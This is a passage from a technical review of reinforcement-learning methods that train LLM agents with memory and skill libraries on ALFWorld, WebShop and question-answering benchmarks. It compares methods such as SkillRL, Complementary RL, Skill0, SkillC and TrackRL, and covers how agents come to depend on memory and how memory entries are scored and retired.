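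SkillRL also relies heavily on its teacher, o3. When the seven-billion-parameter model took over o3's role, SkillRL reached only 42.5% on ALFWorld and 19.6% on WebShop. This comparison seems to change two things, since the small model also had to write its own practice solutions. EvolveR's comparison changed only who wrote the principles, which may explain why a three-billion-parameter model managed without a teacher there.

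A much stronger model improved with skills it wrote itself. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about 1.1 trillion parameters, went from 71.2% on ALFWorld without training to 88.5% with its own skills and 91.4% with o3's. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough before it can write useful skills for itself, but they tested only two models, which is too few to locate that threshold.

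Another concern is that o3 may have read failed attempts at the same games that produced the final score. During training, it writes new skills after reading failures on the validation set. Xia and colleagues don't name a separate set of test games for ALFWorld, and the benchmark officially calls its held-out games "validation" sets. o3 is told to write skills that would help avoid the failures it reads, and such a skill could easily fit one kitchen too closely. The fixed library gives a more cautious figure because o3 never saw the validation failures. It scored 84.4%, still 6.8 points above plain GRPO, although that number includes the advantage of the fine-tuning.

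On the question-answering datasets, SkillRL averaged 47.1%, four points more than EvolveR. Well over half of that lead came from Bamboogle, where SkillRL scored 73.8% and EvolveR scored 54.4%.

The claim about shorter prompts is also overstated. Xia and colleagues state that skills compress trajectories by a factor of 10 to 20, but their code page lists a reduction of 10 to 20%. In the one comparison they measured, prompts averaged about 1,450 tokens with raw trajectories and just under 1,300 with skills, about 10% fewer.

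Both figures could be true only if the memory were a small part of the prompt, since the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the skills were a tenth as long as the trajectories they replaced, a saving of 150 tokens would mean that the trajectories took up only about 170 tokens per prompt. That is less than the short tomato episode, and the ALFWorld trajectories that other researchers retrieved averaged about 1,500 tokens each. The smaller figure is therefore the better one to use for planning.

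### Training on whole trajectories

Raw trajectories gave the worst ALFWorld result in Xia and colleagues' tests of SkillRL, but they worked very well for Ferraz and colleagues. One likely reason is that the trajectories differed in quality. Xia and colleagues' came from the base model, which succeeds in only about 15% of games, whereas Ferraz and colleagues' came mostly from the scripted expert.

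One study used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For each training game, it put the two most similar stored trajectories in the prompt and trained the model to reproduce the expert's next action. To reduce the computing resources needed, it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed.

They also made the test harder than the usual ALFWorld split by training the model only on the easier task types and testing it on types it had never practiced, as if an agent had learned to clean objects and now had to heat them. At test time the memory held expert trajectories of the new types. The table gives the success rates on these types in percent.

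| Model | Trained and tested without memory | Memory added only at the test | Memory in training and at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8 billion) | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |

This is good evidence that a model can learn to read a memory on some tasks and use that skill on others. The four-billion-parameter model could barely use the trajectories until it had trained with them. Training with a memory mattered much less on the task types the models had practiced, where Qwen2.5 scored 86.3% without it and 84.9% with it.

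The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks. Ministral's score rose from 15.6% to 42.2%, and Gemma's didn't improve. The main test also favors the agents, because each could read correct solutions to the same type of task, written by a perfectly consistent author.

Ferraz and colleagues therefore tried poorer memories with Ministral. The trained agent still did well on ALFWorld when its memory held only five expert trajectories per task type, and when it held trajectories from a larger language model that made more mistakes. In another test, the agent failed all 61 hard games without memory, then improved substantially when it read its own failed attempts and tried again. The same procedure lowered its success rate on ScienceWorld, so this training does not reliably teach an agent to learn from its own failures.

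### A graph that learns which strategies help

Reinforcement learning can also train retrieval. In *From Experience to Strategy*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a memory for question answering as a three-layer network. The first layer contains past questions, the second contains simplified paths the agent took on those questions, such as "plan, search, analyze, answer", and the third contains strategies that GPT-4o wrote by comparing successful and failed paths. Each link between layers has a weight.

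For a new question $q$, the score of a strategy $m$ adds up every route that leads to it:

$$\rho(m \mid q) = \sum_{q_i,\, t_j} \text{sim}(q, q_i)\; w(q_i, t_j)\; w(t_j, m)$$

Here $q_i$ is a past question and $t_j$ is a path. A route through a past question with similarity 0.8 and links of 0.5 and 0.9 adds $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.36$.

To train the weights, the system answers each question twice, once with a strategy in the prompt and once without. The difference in reward,

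$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

strengthens the links that led to the strategy if it is positive and weakens them if it is negative. A strategy gets no credit for a question that the agent would have answered correctly anyway. MemRL's usefulness number lacks this safeguard. The price is an extra attempt at every question used for this training.

Xia, Xu and colleagues built the memory from 1,000 HotpotQA questions and trained its weights on 5,000 more. They then trained the agent with GRPO on the remaining HotpotQA questions, with retrieved strategies in the prompt. The table gives the average scores on all seven question-answering sets.

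| Memory during training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (Search-R1) | 0.375 | 0.395 |
| ExpeL's insights | 0.337 | 0.371 |
| Raw trajectories | 0.415 | 0.400 |
| Trained graph | 0.426 | 0.408 |

Both models scored highest with the graph, but it beat raw trajectories by only about 0.01. Surprisingly, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one with either kind of memory, so results probably vary by 0.01 or 0.02 between training runs. ExpeL's insights lowered the score of both models, so training with advice can produce a worse agent than training without it.

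### Mixing guided and unguided attempts

SkillRL and the graph memory give advice to every attempt in a group. RetroAgent gives lessons from memory to only half the attempts. *AgentEvolver* (2025) had already described mixing guided and unguided attempts in an adjustable proportion.

The mixture can produce a training signal when uniform groups produce none. Suppose the agent always fails the tomato task without the sink entry and always succeeds with it.

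| Attempts that have the entry | Successes out of 8 | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | all 0 |
| All eight | 8 | all 0 |
| Four | 4 | +1 with the entry, −1 without |

In the mixed group, the advantage does show that the entry helped. The update makes walking to the sink more likely when the entry is in the prompt, and it makes the failed actions less likely when it isn't. None of the attempts without the entry walked to the sink, so GRPO has no unguided success to reinforce. The agent can learn to walk to the sink without the entry only because both cases share the same weights.

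RetroAgent also gives credit for partial progress. After each episode, the model estimates the share of the task it completed, $\phi$, and the attempt earns an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

where $\Phi$ is the highest success rate that any earlier group has reached on that task. Suppose a shopping attempt finds the right product but doesn't buy it, and the model puts its progress at 0.6. If the best group so far succeeded a quarter of the time, the attempt earns 0.35. Once a group has succeeded three quarters of the time, the same attempt earns nothing.

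With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, RetroAgent averaged 95.6% on ALFWorld over three training runs, compared with 77.3% for GRPO, and 82.3% on WebShop, compared with 66.9%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible, the average rose from 11.2% to 38.3%, and on Minesweeper it rose from 39.3% to 48.2%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on WebShop. The figures are success rates in percent, with the spread between runs. Every row after the first includes a change to how GRPO adds up the reward over an episode's steps.

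| Training method | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| Changed reward sum, no memory | 74.7 ± 2.7 |
| Plus lessons found by similarity | 70.1 ± 5.5 |
| Plus lessons found by similarity and past success | 69.5 ± 8.7 |
| Plus lessons, with a bonus for rarely used ones | 78.6 ± 1.6 |
| Plus progress rewards, no lessons | 79.7 ± 3.1 |
| Full RetroAgent | 82.3 ± 1.6 |

About half of the total gain came from the changed reward sum, which doesn't involve memory. Progress rewards raised the score to 79.7% with no lessons in the prompt. Ordinary similarity search lowered the average and made the runs less consistent. It kept retrieving the same few lessons, some of them more than 15 times. The memory helped only after the bonus for rarely used lessons spread the choices more evenly.

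The evidence for the half-and-half split itself is weak. In an earlier test with the original reward sum, the success rate was 75.3% when half the group received lessons and 72.9% when the whole group did. The half-group runs varied by 4.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

RetroAgent did best when training also rewarded the model for correctly judging whether it had succeeded in an episode. Without that reward, its judgments became less accurate as it got better at the shopping task. An agent that writes its own memory may therefore need separate training for the writing, because training on the task alone can make it worse at reflection.

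### Lessons from groups that teach GRPO nothing

All-fail and all-success groups are especially wasteful in web research, since each attempt requires reading long pages and running many searches. *Evolving Rollouts*, also from ICML 2026, describes a training method that summarizes each batch of attempts into strategies and stores them for later attempts to look up. Lessons from an all-fail group can then help a later group on a similar task.

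An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way did better on average than Qwen3-30B-A3B across three sets of hard research questions (GAIA, xBench and Humanity's Last Exam). A four-billion-parameter model came close to Qwen3-30B-A3B on two of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the comparison is less uneven than the total parameter counts suggest.

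The method depends heavily on the writer, which in an all-fail group has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

### Training one model to act and to write

Several systems from 2026 train memory writing together with acting, and they have to decide how to reward an entry that helps only later. In *SkillRise*, one model works through a series of related tasks of increasing difficulty and edits a single skill document between them. Its reward for solving comes from the current task, and its reward for editing comes from the tasks that follow, with later tasks counting less. *SkillRise* beat the strongest competing method by 2.3 to 8.5 points on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

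*Skill1* trains one model to choose a skill, use it and write a new one, all from the outcome of the task. It attributes the slow trend in success rates to the choice of skills and the quick fluctuations to the writing of new ones. This division is an assumption, and a bad choice can also cause a sudden drop. *Evolving-RL* (2026) also trains skill extraction and skill use together, and reached 96.0% on ALFWorld with skills in the prompt.

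These results are close to the ceiling of the usual ALFWorld test, where supervised fine-tuning without any memory already scored 94.1%, so a two-point lead there is weak evidence that a trained writer helps. SkillRise's gains over a series of related tasks are more informative, because the model can benefit on each task from what it wrote after the previous one.

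## Keeping the policy from depending on the memory

Most of the trained agents in the previous section could read their memory during the test, so their scores don't show how well they would do without it. The *memory-off test* measures this by running the trained agent with an empty memory.

The test for dependence compares the agent without its memory to a control, which is the same starting model trained for equally long without any memory. If the agent scores lower than the control, training with the memory has left its weights worse off. The gap between the agent's own scores with and without its memory measures what the entries add at run time, so a large gap may only mean that the memory is useful.

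### Why the weights can fall behind

When every attempt has an entry $m$ in its prompt, GRPO moves the weights roughly in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, m)\,]$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the advantage of the attempt and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that raises the attempt's probability fastest. Every term contains $m$, so the policy without the entry, $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$, changes only because it shares its weights with the guided one.

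The shared weights may not carry over the right behavior. Language models can already follow instructions, so following the prompt is probably easier to learn than the rule itself.

Good advice can also end the training signal too early. Suppose the agent succeeds in one of eight attempts at the tomato task without the sink entry and in all eight with it. Every attempt in a guided group then has an advantage of zero, so training on that task stops, whereas the single success in an unguided group would have had an advantage of +2.65.

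### Two sets of memory-off results

Wu and colleagues ran the test on EvolveR, whose agent searches a store of principles while it answers questions. They trained each agent once and cut off its access to the store only during the test. The scores are averages over the seven question-answering sets.

| Size of the agent's model | Memory on | Memory off | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
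| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.150 | 0.078 | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.270 | 0.123 | 54% |
| 3 billion | 0.382 | 0.340 | 11% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval is indispensable to their method. For the two smaller models, the policy's learned dependence on the memory explains the results at least as well. Without retrieval, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.510 to 0.218 on TriviaQA, where most questions need only one fact. A general principle is unlikely to help that much on such questions. The agent also received extra reward for searching its memory, so it may have come to rely on the search as a step in its routine.

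There is no control for the smaller models. The largest model scores 0.340 with memory off, still above the 0.325 of the best Search-R1 version, which suggests that its weights did improve. But EvolveR's fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could also explain the difference.

In *OPID*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models with plain GRPO and with Skill-GRPO, which puts skills in the prompt during training. They tested Skill-GRPO both with skills in the prompt, marked with an asterisk in their results, and without them, which is a proper memory-off control. The results are success rates in percent.

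| Task and model | GRPO, never had skills | Skill-GRPO, tested with skills | Skill-GRPO, tested without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7 billion | 46.1 | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 75.0 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 81.2 | 88.3 | 69.5 |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion | 38.3 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 63.3 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 72.6 | 81.2 | 71.9 |

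On ALFWorld, the two larger models gained five to seven points with skills available but scored 12 to 15 points below the control once the skills were removed. The success rates for the six task types imply that the methods were tested on different mixes of games, which distorts the averages. Weighting the six types equally shrinks the shortfall to about 11 points for both larger models and 17 for the smallest, so the models did come to depend on the skills.

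This dependence was much weaker outside ALFWorld. Without their skills, the two larger models scored within about two points of the control on WebShop, and the smallest beat it by eight. On the question-answering sets, the shortfall was at most 2.3 points. ALFWorld may differ because a memory entry can state one of its rules outright, so an agent that reads the entry doesn't have to discover the rule.

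### Advice that falls behind the policy

*Complementary RL* (Muhtar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that a memory entry gives advice suited to an earlier version of the agent. "Search the drawers one at a time" helps an agent that wanders, but slows one that has since learned where objects usually are.

Muhtar and colleagues ran a pilot study in a small room from MiniHack, a dungeon game. An agent with a memory built before training learned faster at first, but its lead faded as training went on. An agent whose memory was kept updated by a fixed model did only slightly better than one with no memory. They blame the fixed model, which stayed the same while the agent improved.

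Mediocre entries may also explain part of this. In *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write skills from a seven-billion-parameter agent's failures on ALFWorld and WebShop, then ran the same tasks with and without each new skill. The average benefit stayed close to zero throughout training, and skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 did no better. A minority of the skills helped, while the rest had little effect or did harm. Because the benefit was near zero from the start, it seems more likely that the skills were poorly written than that they went stale.

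Complementary RL trains the writer alongside the agent. Both are Qwen models, the agent with seven billion parameters and the writer with four billion. After each episode, the writer reads the trajectory and the entry that guided it, then adds a new entry, revises the old one or does nothing. The writer's reward for an entry is the average result of the later attempts that use it, counting +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The writer also periodically merges overlapping entries.

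Like MemRL's usefulness number, this reward favors entries that turn up on easy tasks. To correct for this, Muhtar and colleagues could have subtracted the success rate of unguided attempts at the same task, which their training already produces.

### Half the attempts without advice

Muhtar and colleagues found that an agent guided on every attempt stopped improving too early. They therefore adopted *AgentEvolver*'s mixture, giving advice on half the attempts in each group. The unguided half directly trains the policy to act without the memory entry.

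The guided and unguided halves usually have different success rates, so the advantages depend on which attempts are compared. Suppose that three of four guided attempts and one of four unguided attempts succeed. GRPO can compare all eight attempts with one another, or compare each attempt only with the others in its half.

| Attempt | Number | Advantage, all eight together | Advantage, each half separately |
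|---|---|---|---|
| Guided success | 3 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Guided failure | 1 | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Unguided success | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Unguided failure | 3 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

When all eight attempts share one average, the unguided success gets no more credit than a guided one, although it was much harder to achieve. The credit for the four unguided attempts also sums to −2, so the update mostly discourages whatever the agent did without advice. Over very many attempts this would do no harm, because subtracting the same number from every attempt made under one prompt cancels out on average, but with four attempts it adds noise. When each half has its own average, the credit in each half sums to zero and the rare unguided success gets three times the weight of a guided one.

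In Muhtar and colleagues' MiniHack runs, training collapsed when they computed advantages over the whole group, but both halves improved steadily when they computed advantages for each half separately. AgentEvolver, however, computes advantages over the whole group and still gains from its guided attempts.

Separating the halves also has the drawback that the agent learns nothing from a group in which the entry made the difference between success and failure. If all four guided attempts succeed and all four unguided ones fail, every advantage is zero.

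Muhtar and colleagues also trained one agent on three environments at once and ran the memory-off test on it.

| Version | MiniHack | WebShop | ALFWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Untrained writer, memory on | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Untrained writer, memory off | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Complementary RL, memory on | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
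| Complementary RL, memory off | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Without its memory, the Complementary RL agent still beat the control, but by a small margin, more than half of which came from MiniHack. (The three control scores average 0.74, not the 0.75 that Muhtar and colleagues report.) On ALFWorld, the agent scored eight points lower without its memory, only two above the control.

The agent with the untrained writer did far worse than the control even with its memory on, so in this experiment training with bad advice was worse than training with none. The writer's quality also mattered when it was trained, since replacing the trained writer with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the average by about five points.

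### Taking the advice away during training

*Skill0* removes the advice step by step, so that the agent finishes training without any. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Skill0*, start from SkillRL's library and sort it into $N$ files, one for each type of task. Training has $S$ stages, and in stage $s$ the prompt may include at most

$$M_s = \left\lceil N\,\frac{S - s}{S - 1} \right\rceil$$

files, where the brackets mean rounding up. ALFWorld has six files and three stages, so the limits are six, three and zero. The last third of training is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning without a memory, from a better starting point.

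Every ten training steps, the system tests the agent on each type of task with and without the files. It drops any file that no longer helps and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. The measured benefit of the files rose as the agent learned to use them, then fell back towards zero.

The agent was a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images, because Skill0 saves tokens by rendering the prompt text as an image. These are its success rates on ALFWorld.

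| Version | Tested with skills (%) | Tested without skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| Keeps unhelpful files, up to the limit | 81.6 | 78.9 |
| Picks files at random, up to the limit | 76.6 | 62.9 |

A control that used the same picture prompts but no skills scored 78.2%. Agents that had all six files until the end lost 12 to 13 points when Lu and colleagues removed the files, compared with the 20 points Skill-GRPO lost on ALFWorld with a model of the same size.

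Withdrawal alone does not seem to be enough, because an agent with randomly chosen files ended 15 points below the control. The method is also sensitive to how often it measures the files. When it measured them every 20 steps instead of every ten, it scored 78.1%, the same as the control.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillC*, argue that Skill0 measures whether a skill still helps but uses this measurement only to decide when to remove the skill. All eight attempts in a group have the same prompt, so the weight update can't favor a success that didn't need the skill. They call this *internalization blindness*.

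SkillC mixes guided and unguided attempts and adds the two ways of computing advantages together:

$$A = A_{\text{all}} + 0.4\,(A_{\text{half}} \pm C)$$

$A_{\text{all}}$ compares an attempt with the whole group and $A_{\text{half}}$ with its own half. $C$ grows with the gap between the two halves' success rates. SkillC adds $C$ for unguided attempts, subtracts it for guided ones, and sets it to zero when the skill no longer helps. In the example above the gap is 0.5. If $C$ is also 0.5, the unguided success gets +1.89 and each guided success +1.03.

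The formula also adds $C$ to unguided failures, so they count slightly less against the agent. Since $C$ is the same for every attempt under one prompt, it would cancel out over many attempts. It probably helps by offsetting the penalty that a joint comparison puts on the unguided half.

As the gap on validation tasks narrows, SkillC gives advice to fewer attempts and retires skills that no longer help. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over five runs and tested without skills, it scored 90.6% on ALFWorld and 74.0% on WebShop, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for Skill0. The ALFWorld score fell by 2.2 points when Lin and colleagues compared attempts jointly instead of separately within each half, and by 3.3 points when they gave all attempts in a group the same prompt.

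SkillC raised success on two-object tasks from 55.5% to 88.9% but lowered it on the simplest placing tasks from 100% to 88.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to weak signals on tasks the agent had nearly mastered, where SkillC can retire a skill too early. Training steps took 26% longer than with plain GRPO early in training and 21% longer near the end.

The results also look less impressive compared with GiGPO, which never uses a skill. In Lin and colleagues' table, GiGPO scored about the same as SkillC on ALFWorld and 1.2 points lower on WebShop.

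### Training on guided attempts as if they had no guide

Another approach, used in *AgentEvolver*, keeps the guided attempts but deletes the advice from the prompt before computing the update. If the agent walked to the sink because of a memory entry, the update makes walking to the sink more likely in a prompt without that entry.

However, the attempt no longer matches the policy being trained, because an action that was likely with the entry may be very unlikely without it. GRPO's clip stops rewarding further increases in an action's probability once it has risen by a set percentage in one update (28% here), and unlikely actions reach that limit quickly. AgentEvolver raises the limit to 60% for guided attempts with a positive advantage.

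A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain reinforcement learning averaged 57.2% when tested without memory on AppWorld and a benchmark of multi-step software calls. Deleting the advice gave 56.7%, or 65.0% with the higher limit. Almost all of that gain came from AppWorld. An even higher limit sped up the first 20 training steps but hurt the final result.

In the main experiments, where the models trained on tasks the system had written itself, adding the guided attempts raised the average by only 1.8 points for this model and 3.7 points for a seven-billion-parameter model.

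Muhtar and colleagues tried direct imitation. They picked the guided attempts that scored above the unguided half's average, removed all trace of the memory from them, and trained the agent to reproduce them alongside its normal reinforcement learning. On MiniHack, this version did better than Complementary RL at first, but its performance collapsed late in training. They suspect that the settings were poor or that imitating at every step was too much, but they didn't investigate further.

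The imitated text may also have been a problem. A guided attempt can contain reasoning such as "the advice is to check the sink", and a model that learns to write this without any advice in its prompt is learning to refer to advice it hasn't been given.

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by imitating only the commands. The agent first trains with GiGPO and no memory, then writes skills from tasks it solved without guidance. The system tests each skill by running attempts at the same tasks with and without it. It activates skills that consistently help and drops those that consistently hurt.

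In the final phase, the agent learns to produce the guided commands from a prompt without the skill. A command is used for training only if the guided attempts in its group beat the unguided ones on average, and better commands get more weight. For example, if three of four guided attempts and one of four unguided attempts succeed, the group's guided commands are used. The agent learns commands such as "go to sinkbasin 1" but not the reasoning around them.

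A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 93.0% on ALFWorld and 81.3% on WebShop when tested without skills, which is 2.2 and 8.5 points more than GiGPO. GiGPO is a harder baseline to beat than plain GRPO, and the WebShop gain is substantial. The GiGPO figures match those in Lin and colleagues' table, so they probably come from an earlier run rather than a new control.

OPID never puts advice in the prompt while the agent acts. After an episode, a language model writes one skill about the whole attempt and others about its critical steps. The policy that made the attempt then scores its own words twice, with and without the skill in the prompt. For each word or part of a word $y$, the update uses

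$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,[\,\log \pi(y \mid h, \text{skill}) - \log \pi(y \mid h)\,]$$

where $h$ is the history of the episode and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. If the sink skill raises the probability of "sinkbasin" from 0.2 to 0.6, the bracket is about +1.10. If it lowers the probability of repeating the failed command from 0.5 to 0.1, the bracket is about −1.61.

This term still works when all eight attempts fail, because it depends on the skill rather than on a comparison between attempts. But if the skill is wrong, the term would train the agent to produce the wrong words just as strongly.

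With the seven-billion-parameter model, OPID scored 90.0% on ALFWorld and GRPO scored 81.2%. OPID's figure weights the six task types equally, and GRPO's would be 79.8% on that basis, so the comparison slightly understates the gain. With the three-billion-parameter model and 60% of the training games, OPID reached 71.9%, close to the 75.0% that GRPO reached with all of them. With the smallest model, OPID did no better than GRPO on the question-answering datasets.

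### The case for keeping the memory

Training the lessons into the model's weights shortens the prompts. On WebShop, Skill0's seven-billion-parameter agent used about 460 tokens per step without skills and 890 with them, and it performed slightly better without them.

But a designer can correct or extend a memory without retraining the model. If a new version of the game renames "put" to "move", a designer can edit the entries that mention "put", while an agent with the old command in its weights needs more training. Skill0 and SkillC also begin with a fixed set of skills matched to known task types, so a new type of task requires new skills and more training.

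The memory often still helps at run time. Complementary RL's agent scored 0.82 with it and 0.78 without. On WebShop, the seven-billion-parameter Skill-GRPO agent with skills made two more successful purchases out of 128 than OPID's agent. Lin and colleagues list ALFWorld scores of 97.5% for Skill1 and 94.9% for RetroAgent, both of which keep their memory during the test. The methods differ in much besides the memory, so comparisons between them are only rough.

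*OPD-Evolver* (2026) describes training for agents that are meant to keep their memory permanently. The agents learn to choose memory entries, use them, write new ones and manage the store. Agents with four and nine billion parameters beat other memory systems on four benchmarks and came close to models with hundreds of billions.

Designers can combine the two approaches. An agent trained with half its attempts unguided can work without its memory and can still use one afterwards. This is probably the best default when tasks or tools change often. Rules that never change, such as having to stand at the sink, are good candidates for training into the weights, while details that may change, such as a file's location or a command's current name, belong in the memory.

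## Scoring, revising and deleting entries

A memory needs upkeep as it is used, because new episodes add near-copies of old entries, some entries are wrong from the start, and others become outdated as the agent improves, as some advice does in Complementary RL. A system can merge, delete or rewrite entries, but it first needs to estimate how useful each one is.

### Merging duplicates

Merging near-identical entries, as EvolveR does (Wu et al.), saves space and pools evidence. Suppose the memory holds the sink entry twice in different words. The agent has succeeded in three of four episodes with one copy and in its only episode with the other. Neither copy has been used much, but the merged entry has four successes in five uses.

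*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents TrackRL, a training method that rejects a new entry if it is too similar to an existing one. TrackRL also compares new entries with those it has already removed as harmful, to keep the same bad advice from coming back in similar words.

### A score from successes and uses

The simplest way to rate an entry is to count how often the agent succeeds with it in the prompt:

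$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{uses} + 2}$$

The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a new entry's score starts at 0.5. A single result then moves it only to 0.67 or 0.33, instead of 1 or 0.

| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| New entry | 0.50 |
| One failure | 0.33 |
| Two failures | 0.25 |
| One success, four failures | 0.29 |
| 18 successes, two failures | 0.90 × 20 uses gives 19/22 = 0.86 |

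With a cut-off of 0.3, the system removes an entry after only two uses if both fail. If the agent succeeds half the time with an entry, the system has a one in four chance of removing it this early. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the chance is 64%, even if the agent would almost never succeed without the entry.

A bigger problem is that an entry's score depends on which tasks retrieve it. In this made-up example, the agent has used each of two entries 20 times.

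| | "Read the goal carefully" | Sink entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that retrieve it | Easy | Hard |
| Success without the entry | 90% | 5% |
| Success with the entry | 90% | 20% |
| Score after 20 uses | 0.86 | 0.23 |

The system would keep the useless entry and delete the one that quadruples the agent's success rate.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues call this *difficulty confounding*. They use *free-riding* for cases where every entry in a prompt gets credit for a success that only one of them produced. Both problems affect MemRL's usefulness number. One of EvolveR's prompts instructs the model to list the principles it is applying and explain how each contributes. A system could credit only the listed principles, but the model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

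### Attempts with and without the entry

Running the same task with and without an entry gives a better estimate of its value. When only some of the attempts in a GRPO group get advice, this comparison needs no extra runs.

Tu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL*, do this in a method called D2Skill. Four of the eight attempts at each task receive skills and four don't. The difference in success rate, $\Delta$, updates the usefulness $u$ of the skills about the whole task:

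$$u \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\,u + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the newest result counts. If three of the four guided attempts succeed and one of the four unguided ones does, $\Delta$ is 0.5. If all eight succeed, $\Delta$ is 0, so an entry that the agent reads only on easy tasks earns nothing.

A single group gives a very rough estimate. When the true success rate is 50%, the difference between two sets of four attempts has a standard error of about 35 percentage points. Averaging about 50 such groups reduces that to five points.

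D2Skill also stores advice about single steps, such as where to look next after finding an empty container. It scores each of these skills by the result of the attempt that used it, minus the unguided success rate. This corrects for easy tasks, but every step skill used in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even if it didn't help.

When the store exceeds its size limit, D2Skill deletes the skills with the lowest usefulness scores. It keeps recent skills and adds a bonus to the scores of those the agent has rarely retrieved. Tu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time while training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld.

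| Version | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full D2Skill | 72.7 |
| No unguided half | 68.8 |
| Retrieval ignores usefulness | 64.8 |
| No deletion | 57.8 |
| No skills (GRPO) | 53.9 |

Without deletion, D2Skill was only about four points better than GRPO without any skills. Each figure is the highest from regular checks on 128 games during training, which inflates every version's result. The 15-point loss from keeping every skill is about 19 games, so it is probably real, but the loss from dropping the unguided half is only five games and could be chance.

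D2Skill has a weakness that unguided attempts can't fix. If three task skills are in the prompt, all three get the same $\Delta$. *R²Orch* (2026) avoids this by hiding one skill at a time. It trains a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to organize teams of agents, with the aim of eventually needing no skills. For each task, the system makes five attempts and hides the skill under test from three of them, chosen at random. The other skills stay in the prompt. The skill's estimated effect is

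$$z = \bar{y}_{\text{visible}} - \bar{y}_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $\bar{y}$ is the success rate of that part of the group. The assignment is random, so over many groups $z$ averages out to the skill's true effect on the tasks that test it.

The overall success rate can't substitute for this comparison. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on one task with or without the skill, while on another task the skill raises its success rate from 30% to 80%. If the skill is hidden in three attempts and visible in two, the expected overall success rate is 50% on both tasks. This matters particularly in R²Orch, whose training favors tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

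The system withdraws a skill after at least 12 comparisons if the expected loss from removing it is no more than two percentage points. It keeps testing withdrawn skills on 30% of tasks and can restore them.

Retesting matters because one skill can make up for the loss of another. Suppose an agent can clean objects if it has either the sink entry or an entry about checking its location after "Nothing happens". Removing either entry would do no harm, but removing both could make the agent fail every cleaning task. R²Orch withdrew 12 skills in the reported runs, never two in the same round.

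Withdrawing skills mattered much more than the rule for choosing which ones to withdraw. In tests without skills, averaged over five runs, the full method succeeded on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.8% when a success-rate threshold decided the withdrawals and 77.8% when the system never withdrew a skill. On WebShop, which wasn't part of the training, the figures were 91.1%, 87.7% and 76.1%.

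### Following an entry from trial to retirement

Testing one entry at a time is slow in a large store. TrackRL tosses a separate coin for every retrieved entry in every attempt to decide whether to include it in the prompt. In a group of eight attempts, the sink entry might appear in five prompts and the fridge entry in four, in different combinations. The system can estimate the effects of both entries from the same attempts.

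Groups with a more even split count for more. With $n^+$ attempts that have the entry and $n^-$ that don't, a group has the weight

$$w = \frac{n^+ n^-}{n^+ + n^-}$$

so a four-four split has a weight of 2 and a seven-one split has a weight of 0.875. The weighted average of the differences in success rate is the entry's *utility*. TrackRL gradually discounts older groups because the policy that produced them has changed.

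A utility near zero can mean either that the entry is useless or that the agent has learned its content. To tell these apart, TrackRL also tracks *mastery*, the agent's success rate when the system selects an entry but withholds it. Mastery uses the smoothed formula above but counts only the withheld attempts. The system tracks mastery only for advice about whole tasks, since an agent can succeed without a hint about one step for many reasons other than having learned it.

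| What happens to the entry | When |
|---|---|
| Stays on trial | There are too few comparisons to judge it. |
| Removed as harmful | Its utility is below zero even at the top of its uncertainty range. |
| Retired | It has no positive utility, and the agent reliably succeeds without it, more often than is usual for that type of task. |
| Kept | None of the above applies. |

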